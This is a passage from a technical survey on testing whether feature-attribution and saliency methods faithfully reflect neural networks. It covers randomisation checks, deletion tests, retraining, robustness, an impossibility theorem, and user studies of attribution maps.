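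| ContextCite | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.46 |

TyDiQA and HotpotQA are sets of questions about Wikipedia articles. The last two columns come from multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. "Needed and enough" combines how much of the accuracy gained from the documents remains with only the top passage and how much is lost when that passage is removed. ContextCite has the best LDS partly because it fits its scores to the effects of random deletions, and LDS measures that same fit. TracLLM is much better at finding a passage that determines whether the answer is correct, which is probably more useful to someone checking an answer.

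The final column compares each method's rankings before and after the model was trained on text that included some of the passages. A value of 1 means the rankings were identical. Once a model has learned a fact, deleting the passage that states it may barely change the response, so the passage gets a low score. This is the same redundancy as in the two-word example, except that the second copy is in the model's parameters. Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to identify which passages the model had trained on. Their best result was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

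They regard the low scores as unfaithful because the passage still supports the answer. But the scores correctly show that the response doesn't depend on that text. A low score doesn't mean that the passage is irrelevant. *TracLLM* suggests a check that takes only one more run: compute the probability of the same response with no documents in the prompt. If that probability is already high, the model's own knowledge is part of the explanation.

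AI agents complicate attribution further because a statement may depend on an earlier step that itself depended on a document. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies attribution repeatedly, tracing a statement to the step it relied on and then that step to its own sources. With scores from ContextCite, this was more accurate than a single attribution over the whole conversation on every accuracy measure, for all four models tested.

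## Testing whether the scores reflect the network

A saliency map is faithful if its scores match what drives the network's output. Nobody knows which pixels a trained network relied on, so researchers check whether the map has properties that a faithful one should have. Randomising the network's parameters is a good first test because it takes little time and can rule a method out. Most people will skip retraining because it takes so much computation.

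| Test | A good result | A bad map that can still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the network's parameters | The map changes | Fresh random noise |
| Delete or insert features in order of score | The output falls or rises quickly | A map fitted to the network's reactions to damaged inputs |
| Remove the top features and retrain | The new network is less accurate | A map of whatever predicts the label, whether or not the network uses it |
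| Use a network or dataset with a known answer | The map matches the answer | A map from a method that only works in simple cases |
| Compare several methods | The maps agree | A map with an error that all the methods share |
| Change the input slightly | The map hardly changes | The same map for every input |

### Randomising the parameters

The test compares the trained network's map with a map computed for the same input after the network's learned parameters are replaced with random numbers. This replacement erases everything the network learned, so if the two maps look the same, they can't be showing what it learned.

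In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether attribution maps change when a network's weights are randomised. They used Inception v3, a classifier of photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomised the layers block by block, starting at the output, and measured how similar the map was to the original at each stage. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps did not, even when the whole network was random. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, produced pictures much like the guided backpropagation maps.

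A second experiment used networks trained on shuffled labels until they got more than 95% of those labels right, which is possible only by memorising them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks, the outline of a bird was still visible in both methods' maps, and ranking the pixels by the size of their scores gave much the same order as before. But when they ranked the signed scores, the correlation with the original ranking dropped to about zero almost immediately. The outline stays visible because both methods multiply a slope by the input, or by its difference from the baseline, so a pixel far from the baseline tends to get a large score whatever the slope is.

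Two of the developers of integrated gradients had already objected to an earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Their reply, *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), pointed out that nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black. With a black baseline, those pixels score exactly zero in every network, and the shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 if half of their positions are zero in both. Leaving out the black pixels reduced the correlation to about 0.4, and two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same image give the same value. The correlation fell to zero when the scores kept their signs.

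So integrated gradients does respond to the parameters, and it only seemed not to because of the way people compared and drew the maps. But a map drawn without the signs of the scores will still mislead readers in the same way.

The verdict on guided backpropagation has also become less clear. A digit image contains only a digit, so the correct maps for a trained network and a random one might both reasonably highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each input was a pair of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation each highlighted the photograph that mattered when the network was trained, but highlighted both photographs when it was random. These results are example maps rather than averages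 over many images, but they show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, found two problems with using the randomization test to rank methods. One is that noisy maps score extremely well. SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity, depends on how two maps vary together, and unrelated noisy maps don't, so they count as very different. Gradient maps of deep networks look much like noise, so they get an unearned advantage.

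The other problem is that randomising from the output end leaves the early layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layers above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer in one such network, ResNet-34, the class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should not change much here, so a method whose map changed more would get a better test result because its map was wrong.

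Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their smooth version averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which removes much of the advantage of noisy methods. The results for gradients and SmoothGrad got worse, while guided backpropagation was barely affected. Their efficient version randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disorderly the map becomes:

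- (ξ(random) − ξ(original)) / ξ(original)

Here ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. This version ranked guided backpropagation above gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result.

Neither repair is fully convincing. A map of random numbers should always rank last, but LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad sometimes ranked below it in the efficient version. Hedström and colleagues rated the reliability of each version of the test from 0 to 1, and none scored above 0.74. All ten attribution methods they tried gave at least somewhat different maps when the network was randomised.

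Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to answer yes or no, and that seems right. A map that doesn't change is a serious warning, but a larger change doesn't make one map better than another. The result depends on the task and the network, so running the test on the network in question is better than relying on a published list of methods that passed.

### Deleting and inserting features

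The deletion test replaces features with a baseline value one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring feature, and plots the network's output. If the scores are good, the output falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from the baseline and restores features in the same order, so good scores give a large area.

In the running example at (1, 0.5), with a baseline of (0, 0), there are only two possible orders. Taking the area as the average output after each step gives:

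| Order | Outputs during insertion | Area | Outputs during deletion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25 |
| x2 first | 0.5, 1 | 0.75 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and RISE all put x1 first, which is the better order on both curves. They therefore get the same result, even though their scores for x2 range from 0 to 0.75. The curves test only the order of the features, so they can't show whether a split of 2/3 and 1/3 is better than one of 3/4 and 1/4.

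A related measure, usually called fidelity, does use the sizes of the scores. It is computed by deleting random sets of features, as in the LDS for prompts, and correlating the total score of each set with the resulting drop in output.

Both kinds of test share a weakness with every method that removes features. The output may fall because the altered input looks strange, not because the evidence has gone. The result also depends on what replaces the removed features. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, measured the insertion area minus the deletion area on ConvNeXt, an image network. RISE scored 0.27 and integrated gradients 0.14 when random noise replaced the removed features, and 0.20 and 0.16 when a blurred copy of the image did. The ranking of the methods was stable, but the difference between these two fell from 0.13 to 0.04. A small lead with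 one kind of replacement is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

### Removing features and retraining

Retraining avoids the problem of strange inputs. In ROAR ("Remove and Retrain"), proposed by Hooker and colleagues, the researcher removes the highest-scoring features from every example in the dataset, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does with random features removed, the high-scoring features were important. Because the new network was trained on inputs with gaps, the gaps should not lower its accuracy merely by being unfamiliar.

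However, the accuracy is now measured on a different network. Suppose that half of the records (x1, x2) are (0, 0) with label 0 and half are (1, 0.5) with label 1, and that the original network outputs x1. A correct attribution gives all the credit to x1. After the researcher removes x1 and retrains, the new network learns to use x2 and is still right every time. ROAR would give the attribution a poor score, although it correctly described the original network.

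ROAR measures whether the removed features held information about the label that the remaining features can't replace. This helps when deciding which measurements to stop collecting, but it describes the data, not the network being explained. The gaps left by removal can also distort the result. If a method removes dog-shaped areas from pictures of dogs, the new network can learn to identify dogs by the shape of the gap.

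The other obstacle is the amount of computation that retraining requires. Testing five methods at four levels of removal takes 20 rounds of training, and more if each is repeated to allow for random variation. People also often need to explain models they cannot retrain, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*.

### Networks and data with known answers

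Researchers can sometimes set up a test in which they know the right answer in advance. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes one such test, called a "white box check". The researcher trains a model simple enough to read, applies the attribution method as if the model were a black box, and compares the scores with the model's known reasoning.

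Testing an attribution method on a model with a known formula works best when the model is linear. Methods that are complete and linear, and that give unused features zero, must all agree on such a model if they share a baseline, so a different result from one of them probably means a bug. The check is quick and worth running on any new software. It is less decisive when features interact, because even a network's full formula doesn't determine how to split the credit between them.

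Large networks are too complicated to understand by inspection, so researchers test maps on data they have designed. In another experiment, Yona and Greenfeld drew extra shapes, such as rectangles and circles, on images of digits. They trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, both to 99% accuracy. For the same image, a good map should highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and the example maps did.

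A network can only be relied on to use the intended evidence if it solves the task, so *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* recommends reporting its accuracy. The network for pairs of photographs reached only about 77%, which makes it less certain that it used the intended evidence. Even a perfectly accurate network may use more of the image than its designer intended. To find the espresso, the network has to tell it apart from the baboon, so a small positive score for the baboon isn't necessarily a mistake.

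Kamp and colleagues ran experiments with random tokens and labels, another case with a known answer because there is nothing to learn. On sequences of full stops and commas, plain gradients on ModernBERT strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated gradients spread its top scores more evenly across positions but favoured full stops over commas. Where position bias was stronger, token bias tended to be weaker, and vice versa, and ModernBERT was not simply less biased than the older BERT.

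Someone using attribution on text could run a simple version of this check by counting how often the top score lands on the first word, the last word or a punctuation mark across a few hundred inputs. A strong pattern could still be genuine, because the first word may well matter more in real text. Retraining the network on shuffled labels would help to show whether the pattern is genuine.

### Comparing methods with one another

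Many people run several methods and see whether they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they often saw disagreements.

The data scientists defined disagreement in fairly similar ways. They looked for differences in which features came top (21 of 25), in the signs of the top features (19), in their order (18), and in the relative order of particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score (16). Nearly all thought the values themselves weren't comparable between methods. One gave the example of a refused loan where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

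Krishna and colleagues turned these ideas into six measures of agreement. The simplest compares the k highest-scoring features from each method:

- feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

If two top-five lists have three features in common, their agreement is 0.6. The average agreement between two random lists is the length of the list divided by the total number of features. In a credit model with 14 features, chance agreement is 0.36, so 0.6 is only moderately better than chance. For an image with 50,000 pixels, chance agreement is 0.0001, so 0.6 would be remarkably high. Other measures count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign, or both in the two lists.

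With these measures, they found disagreements across different types of model and data. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one to rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

When two attribution methods disagree, it helps to check first whether they explain the same output, use the same baseline and measure the same quantity. If any of these differ, both methods can be right. If two estimates of the same quantity conflict, such as those from two runs of KernelSHAP, at least one needs more samples.

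Attribution methods can share a fault, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. For network A at (1, 0.5), the gradient, gradient times input and both LRP rules all give (0, 0), which would mean that neither input contributed anything to the output of 1.

There is some evidence for distrusting a method whose explanations differ from those of other methods. Kamp and colleagues found that the method that differed most was also the most biased, both on their artificial data and on real English sentences. But on the artificial data, this result follows partly from how they measured bias, which was as the distance from an even spread. If most methods are close to even, the one furthest from the group will usually be the furthest from even as well.

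### Changing the input slightly

If two inputs are nearly the same and the network treats them the same way, their maps should be similar. The usual test makes small changes to an input, recomputes the map each time and records the largest or average difference from the original map. The method is robust if this difference is small.

In the running example, changing the input from (0.5, 0.49) to (0.5, 0.51) barely changes the output, from 0.99 to 1. The gradient jumps from (1, 1) to (0, 0), while the integrated gradients scores change only from (0.5, 0.49) to about (0.495, 0.505), so integrated gradients is far more robust here. But the gradient is correct at both inputs, because the function's slope does change suddenly when the inputs add up to 1. A lack of robustness can therefore be a property of the network, and a method that hid it would be less faithful.

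In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests often fail to separate weaknesses of the network from weaknesses of the attribution method. For one example image, they added random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. The pictures still looked alike, but the network classified many of them differently, so there was no reason to expect similar attribution maps.

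Their alternative compares maps only between images for which the network gives similar outputs. For each input, they train a generator to produce lookalike images with the same predicted class and a class score within a fixed distance of the original's. Training takes from under a minute for a tiny image to about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

To compare the measures, researchers trained a good and a poor network on each of three image datasets. An older measure, sensitivity, ranked the attribution methods differently for the good and poor networks. On small colour photographs, it ranked integrated gradients last for the good network and fourth for the poor one. The new measure ranked the methods the same way for both networks on every dataset.

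A stable ranking is an improvement, but it may still be wrong. The definition of "similar" is also loose, since the examples allow the class score to change by up to 5, which can multiply the odds of a class by almost 150 if the other class scores stay fixed. The measure also uses the raw distance between maps, so dividing every attribution score by ten would make any method look ten times as robust. A fair comparison of methods would first put their attribution scores on a common scale.

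### Why the tests rank methods differently

In the same experiments, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated gradients was less robust but had higher fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues wonder whether there is a general trade-off between the two. There might be, because averaging over nearby inputs makes a map more stable by removing details specific to the actual input. In the extreme case, every input would get the same map, which would be perfectly robust but useless as an explanation.

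Binder and colleagues found an even greater conflict between tests. In each of 1,000 photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches with blurred ones, one at a time. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test. But guided backpropagation had done much worse than those three when the parameters were randomised.

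One plausible explanation is that many image networks depend on the edges of the main object. A map of those edges would then do well in a deletion test for almost any such network, while containing little information about the particular one being explained. If so, both results are correct. The highlighted areas do matter to the output, as the deletion test shows, but the randomisation test shows that the map would have highlighted them whatever the network had learned. A useful control is to put an edge detector through the deletion test as well, because an attribution method that does no better has not been shown to add anything.

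The choice of test also depends on whether the scores are meant to measure sensitivity or contribution. A gradient of (0, 0) at a saturated input correctly describes the effect of small changes, but the deletion test needs a ranking of the features, and equal scores don't provide one.

Rankings become even harder to interpret when someone has designed a method to do well on a particular test. Møller and colleagues did this openly with Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to produce maps, using the area under the insertion and deletion curves as its training target. On four image networks, its average result for insertion minus deletion was 0.49, against 0.42 for RISE and 0.37 for integrated gradients. It came first on three of the networks and fifth on the other. It takes 0.004 seconds per map, while RISE takes almost 13.

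The speed is an advantage, but the high score means less than it would for a method that had not been trained on the curves. A photograph's pixels can be deleted in an enormous number of orders. Some orders lower the output quickly because they remove the evidence the network used, and others because the half-deleted pictures happen to disrupt the network. A method that was not trained on the curve would find the disruptive orders only by luck, whereas training on the curve rewards both kinds equally. The same problem affects GreedyAS, a method that optimises one of the older robustness measures. Kiourti and colleagues therefore expect it to score best on that measure.

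In other tests by Møller and colleagues, Ra-NEM's maps changed least when the input was slightly altered, and they changed almost completely when the explained network was randomised. But the second network takes the explained network's internal values as input, so scrambling those values was bound to change the map, as they acknowledge. They also say that Ra-NEM can focus on the wrong areas, because it predicts a map instead of measuring the effect of changes to the particular input. Ra-NEM's training and the comparison of different fills both used black, blurred and noisy fills. A more demanding test would use a fill that was not used in training, such as patches from other photographs.

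All six tests also assume that the network was trained in good faith. Sarpong and Commey note that people can manipulate explanations with almost no effect on the predictions, so a good test result is weaker evidence when the network's supplier has something to hide.

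## What a score implies about the network's behaviour

For several of the most popular methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, a positive score for income does not imply that a higher income would raise the output, and a score near zero does not imply that the network would hardly react if the feature changed. This is true even if the software computes the scores perfectly. Most people nevertheless draw these conclusions when they read a saliency map.

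In the running example, integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 0.67 at (1, 0.5) and 0.3 at (0.3, 0.2), yet a small change to x1 affects the output only at (0.3, 0.2).

### Two functions with the same score

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that this is a general limit on methods that are both complete and linear. The reason is easiest to see with a single feature t, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Compare two functions:

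- f(t) = t
- g(t) = 4t up to t = 0.5, and 3 − 2t after that

Both f and g output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness requires the scores to sum to this difference, so t, the only feature, must get a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both cases. But raising t from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.8, so the score alone doesn't show whether increasing t would raise or lower the output.

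The same problem arises with more features. If a network computes f(t) plus separate functions of the other features, linearity gives t the same score as it would have if the network computed only f(t). Replacing f with g therefore changes the network's behaviour near the input but leaves every score unchanged.

A score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. Suppose a function rises linearly from 0 to 1 as t goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls linearly back to 0 at the input, t = 1. Then t gets a score of 0, even though the function is falling by 2 per unit of t at the input.

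### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of a score as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know whether the network has some behaviour close to the input, such as an output that rises with t. The user has a rule that takes the attribution scores and answers yes or no, possibly with some randomness. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

- sensitivity: the probability of a yes when the network has the behaviour
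- specificity: the probability of a no when it doesn't

"Sensitivity" here has its statistical meaning, which is unrelated to slopes. Sensitivity and specificity are both worst cases, each being the lowest probability over all the networks the user might be dealing with. A user who ignores the scores and says yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, so a rule is better than guessing only if the two add up to more than 1.

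Under the theorem, no rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method can achieve this:

- specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the set of possible networks includes functions that bend between the baseline and the input, as ReLU networks can. Linear models don't meet this condition, and for them, dividing the score by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the exact slope. The second is that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Otherwise the score might measure a change within that neighbourhood, which would partly answer the user's question.

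The argument then takes four steps:

1. Take one function of t that has the behaviour near the input, and another that lacks it.
2. Leave both functions alone near the input, and change them further away until the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline is the same for both.
3. Build a network from each by adding identical functions of the other features. By completeness and linearity, the two networks get identical scores.
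4. The rule has only the scores to go on, so it says yes with the same probability p for both networks. Its sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

These steps work equally well for any local behaviour the user wants to test, such as whether the output rises steeply or is completely flat.

### Two misreadings

The theorem is easy to misremember as a proof that good attribution methods can't exist. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, say it shows that "completeness and linearity cannot coexist". Sarpong and Commey say it shows that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable.

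Both summaries are wrong. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values are complete and linear, which is why the theorem applies to them. A reader who believes either summary might wrongly treat a method that satisfies these axioms as an exception to the theorem.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, state the theorem correctly but argue that it doesn't apply to their method, which ranks the internal parts of a language model by importance. The ranking is meant to identify which parts preserve the model's output when only the top-ranked ones keep their normal values, and the method learns it by training on that task. Their main reason is that they optimise the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Their other reason is that they learn an order rather than a set of scores that must add up.

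The second reason is the better one, as they also say. Ranking features instead of using their scores does not by itself avoid the theorem. If someone ranks features by their SHAP values, the ranking comes from the scores, so any conclusion drawn from it is still a rule of the kind the theorem covers. A method also gains no support from falling outside the theorem, since random numbers fall outside it too, because they aren't complete.

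### Recourse and spurious features

Two common uses of attribution, recourse and checking for spurious features, depend on the kind of local behaviour that the theorem is about. Recourse means finding a change that would get a person a different decision, such as a higher income for a rejected loan applicant. Spurious features, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray, predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. A user checking for one wants to know whether changing it would change the output.

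Bilodeau and colleagues tested several methods on both tasks, using eight datasets and ten retrained networks per dataset. They varied the cut-off for turning a score into a yes or no and plotted the trade-off between the two kinds of error. Gradients and LIME did better than SHAP and integrated gradients. That makes sense, because gradients and LIME mainly reflect the network's behaviour near the input, while SHAP and integrated gradients use a baseline that may be far from it. Neither gradients nor LIME is complete in general, so the theorem doesn't limit them.

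The theorem guarantees that every rule fails on some networks, but it doesn't show how often training produces such networks, so the experiments are important. A real credit model may look much more like f than like g, and then a rule based on Shapley values could be right most of the time. Outside knowledge can also rule out some of the functions on which a rule fails. If someone knows that the output either only rises or only falls as t increases, a positive score for a value above the baseline shows that it rises, though not how steeply near the input. The results on eight datasets suggest that the problem isn't confined to invented functions, but they can't show how common it is in other networks.

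Gradients can still be a poor guide to recourse because of saturation. At (1, 0.5) in the running example, both slopes are zero, yet reducing x1 by 0.7 lowers the output from 1 to 0.8. Recourse often requires changes this large.

Recourse and robustness can also conflict. Suppose the output is t², and an applicant needs an output of at least 1 and can change t by at most 1. At t = 0.5, only raising t works, and at t = −0.5, only lowering it does. A score that points in a useful direction must therefore be positive at one of these inputs and negative at the other. If the score also changes continuously with t, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it indicates no direction even though a change would work. So no method can always point towards recourse and also be robust, and a method that does badly on a robustness test may still point in the right direction.

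### Asking the network directly

Someone who knows what behaviour to look for can test for it by running the network on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this in their preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) and work out how many runs it takes.

Suppose a user wants to know whether changing one feature, within a range of length d, could raise the output to a target. The user tries n random values from the range and answers yes if any of them reaches the target. A yes is always correct because the user has found a value that works, so the specificity is 1.

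The sensitivity depends on how wide the successful part of the range is. Suppose that the output's peak is above the target by e, and that the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. Then every value within e/L of the peak also reaches the target. These values cover a length of 2e/L, so each random try succeeds with a probability of at least 2e/(Ld), and:

- sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2e/(Ld))ⁿ

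With e = 0.01, d = 0.05 and L = 1, each query has a 40% chance of success. The probability that five queries all miss is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the sensitivity is 92%. Integrated gradients usually takes more computation than these five queries and has no such guarantee.

The formula has a gap, however. If the peak is at one end of the range, half of the successful stretch falls outside it, and the chance per query drops to 20%. This is a common case, since any output that rises steadily with the feature has its peak at the end. More features make the gap much worse:

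| Features changed | Position of the peak | Chance per query | Queries | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well inside the range | 0.4 | 5 | 92% |
| 1 | At one end | 0.2 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | Well inside the range | 0.0001 | 20,000 | 88% |
| 10 | In a corner | 0.0000001 | 20,000 | 0.2% |

For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues give a figure of about 20,000 queries. By their own formula, that is slightly too few to match the 92% for one feature, which would take about 24,000. (In these rows, L limits the change in output when all ten features move by up to one unit each.)

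For one feature, three evenly spaced queries are enough to guarantee finding a peak of this height, wherever it is. With the range numbered from 0 to 0.05, every point lies within 0.01 of a query at 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05. The same grid for ten features needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs. A gradient-based search for a high output will usually need far fewer, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there is no peak.

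L is also a weak point, because it is usually unknown for a trained network. If the true value is 10 rather than 1, each random query has only a 4% chance of success, and five queries find the peak 18% of the time. If L is wrong, a yes is still certain, but a no can be much less reliable than it seems.

Queries are better than attribution for answering a specific question about one or two features. They are of little use to someone who suspects that a network has a fault but doesn't know what it is. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, and the fault might involve any combination of them. In this situation, attribution can be used to suggest what to test.

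### Faults that attribution has exposed

The best-known success of input attribution is the discovery that a classifier recognised horses by a watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) applied LRP to an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of labelled photographs. The maps for horses often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Removing the tag made the classifier stop recognising the horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a car made it label the car a horse. The classifier was an older design, not a deep network, but a deep network could have learned the same shortcut from the same data.

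Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped the maps by similarity, so that a person could look at a few typical maps for each class instead of thousands. This is useful because someone who sees only a handful of examples can easily miss a shortcut that affects one image in five, or dismiss it as a quirk of one picture.

DeGrave and colleagues (2021) examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks were nearly perfect on new images from the same sources as their training data, but much less accurate on images from other hospitals. Attribution maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also text markers and the edges of the images. The researchers then altered images to check that such details affected the output. The drop in accuracy had already shown that there was a problem, and the maps helped the researchers identify its cause.

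In both cases, the fault was visible, stayed in roughly the same place and made no sense to a person who understood the task. The maps led the researchers to suspect the fault, and they confirmed it by editing the images.

Attribution has also helped people attack a text classifier. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect whether the continuation of a story involved someone getting injured, and hired contractors to write injuries that it would miss. Finding one took 20 minutes on average without assistance and 13 minutes with a tool that highlighted influential words. After the researchers trained the classifier further on such attacks, the averages rose to 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it. The tool also suggested replacement words, so the highlighting may account for only part of the time saved. The task suits a method that is only sometimes right, because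 the contractors could check each idea immediately by running the classifier on the new text.

### Faults that it has missed

Finding a fault that someone already suspects is much easier than finding an unknown one. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training networks on images to which they had added known artefacts. None of the three kinds of explanation they compared, including attribution, worked well when the user didn't know what the artefact was. They did particularly badly on artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes highlighted an artefact that the network didn't use, which could lead a developer to waste time trying to remove a shortcut the network hadn't learned.

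Casper and colleagues (2023) used planted triggers, patterns that make a network give a wrong label chosen in advance. Because they knew where the trigger was in each image, they could measure the average distance between an attribution map and a correct mask, with 1 for pixels in the trigger and 0 elsewhere. They tested 16 methods from Captum, a widely used software library. Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but only occlusion, the oldest and one of the simplest, consistently beat a blank map.

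That result is less damning than it sounds. Suppose that a trigger covers 5% of an image, and that a map gives the trigger a score of 1 and everything else 0.1. A person would spot the trigger immediately, but the map's average distance from the mask is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, while a blank map's is only 0.05. The measure penalises faint scores over a large background much more than most readers would. It also favours maps that highlight too little, since one that marked only a single pixel of the trigger would beat the blank map. The poor results show that most of the maps weren't clean outlines of the trigger, but people might still have been able to find it with them.

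A map can also miss a fault because the relevant feature isn't in the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images that contained sheep, then trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network came to rely on the square and often mistook sheep for cows in test images without it. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which doesn't explain the error. The network had called the sheep a cow because the square was missing, and Grad-CAM can't show that a feature is missing.

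Bacha and George's alternative uses the training data to explain a prediction. It first finds the training images that would change the network's parameters in the direction most similar to the change the test image would cause. It then computes which pixels in those training images account for the similarity. For the mistaken sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the map highlighted the square.

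They also tested the method on 1,000 pairs of training and test images, all small colour photographs. For each pair, they kept only the top-scoring 20% of the training image's pixels, took one more training step on it and measured the change in the network's loss, or error, on the test image. The loss fell by 0.08 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% of the pixels raised it by 0.08. So the scores do pick out useful pixels, but the red square is a single example with a planted fault.

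An ordinary method might also have found the square with a different input or baseline. A map for an image of a sheep with a red square could have highlighted it. With a baseline image that contained the square, a complete method could also have given a score to its absence, but choosing that baseline requires already suspecting the square. Looking at maps for correct, confident predictions as well as for mistakes is an easier precaution, because the feature behind a shortcut is usually in the input when the shortcut gives the right answer.

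### What people learn from the maps

In an early test with people, described in the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

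Trust is a weak measure of understanding, though, since a person may distrust a network for the wrong reasons. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, instead tested whether maps helped people predict what a network would do. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from 723 who passed their screening. Each person did one task under one condition. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Only some participants saw attribution maps while studying, and nobody saw them during the test, so a map couldn't give the answer away.

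Another group saw maps of whatever stood out in the picture, computed without the network. This group served as a control, since any coloured overlay might make people pay closer attention. For leaves, its accuracy was about the same as without maps, and for the other two tasks it was slightly lower.

The table gives accuracy in the final session and each method's overall usefulness. Usefulness is accuracy with maps divided by accuracy without them, combined over the three sessions.

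| Task | Final accuracy, no maps | Final accuracy, Grad-CAM | Usefulness, Grad-CAM | Usefulness, plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a network that used the background | 62.9% | 84.1% | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 82.4% | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox, with half of the network's answers wrong | 58.8% | 54.1% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

For huskies and wolves, the improvement was statistically significant with Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad. For leaves, it was significant with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. For foxes, none of the six methods helped. The best method therefore depended on the task, and only SmoothGrad clearly helped in two. Methods that did well on the deletion test were no more useful to people than the others, and possibly slightly less useful.

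Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed for foxes because they show which regions the network uses but not what about those regions matters. If the network uses the snow for wolves and the grass for huskies, knowing the region explains almost everything. If it uses the ears for both foxes, the reader still needs to know whether their shape, size or colour made the difference. The researchers also found, consistent with this, that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The explanation seems likely, but the comparison covers only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. For example, people could barely predict the fox network's output without maps, so its behaviour may have been too erratic for them to learn from fifteen images.

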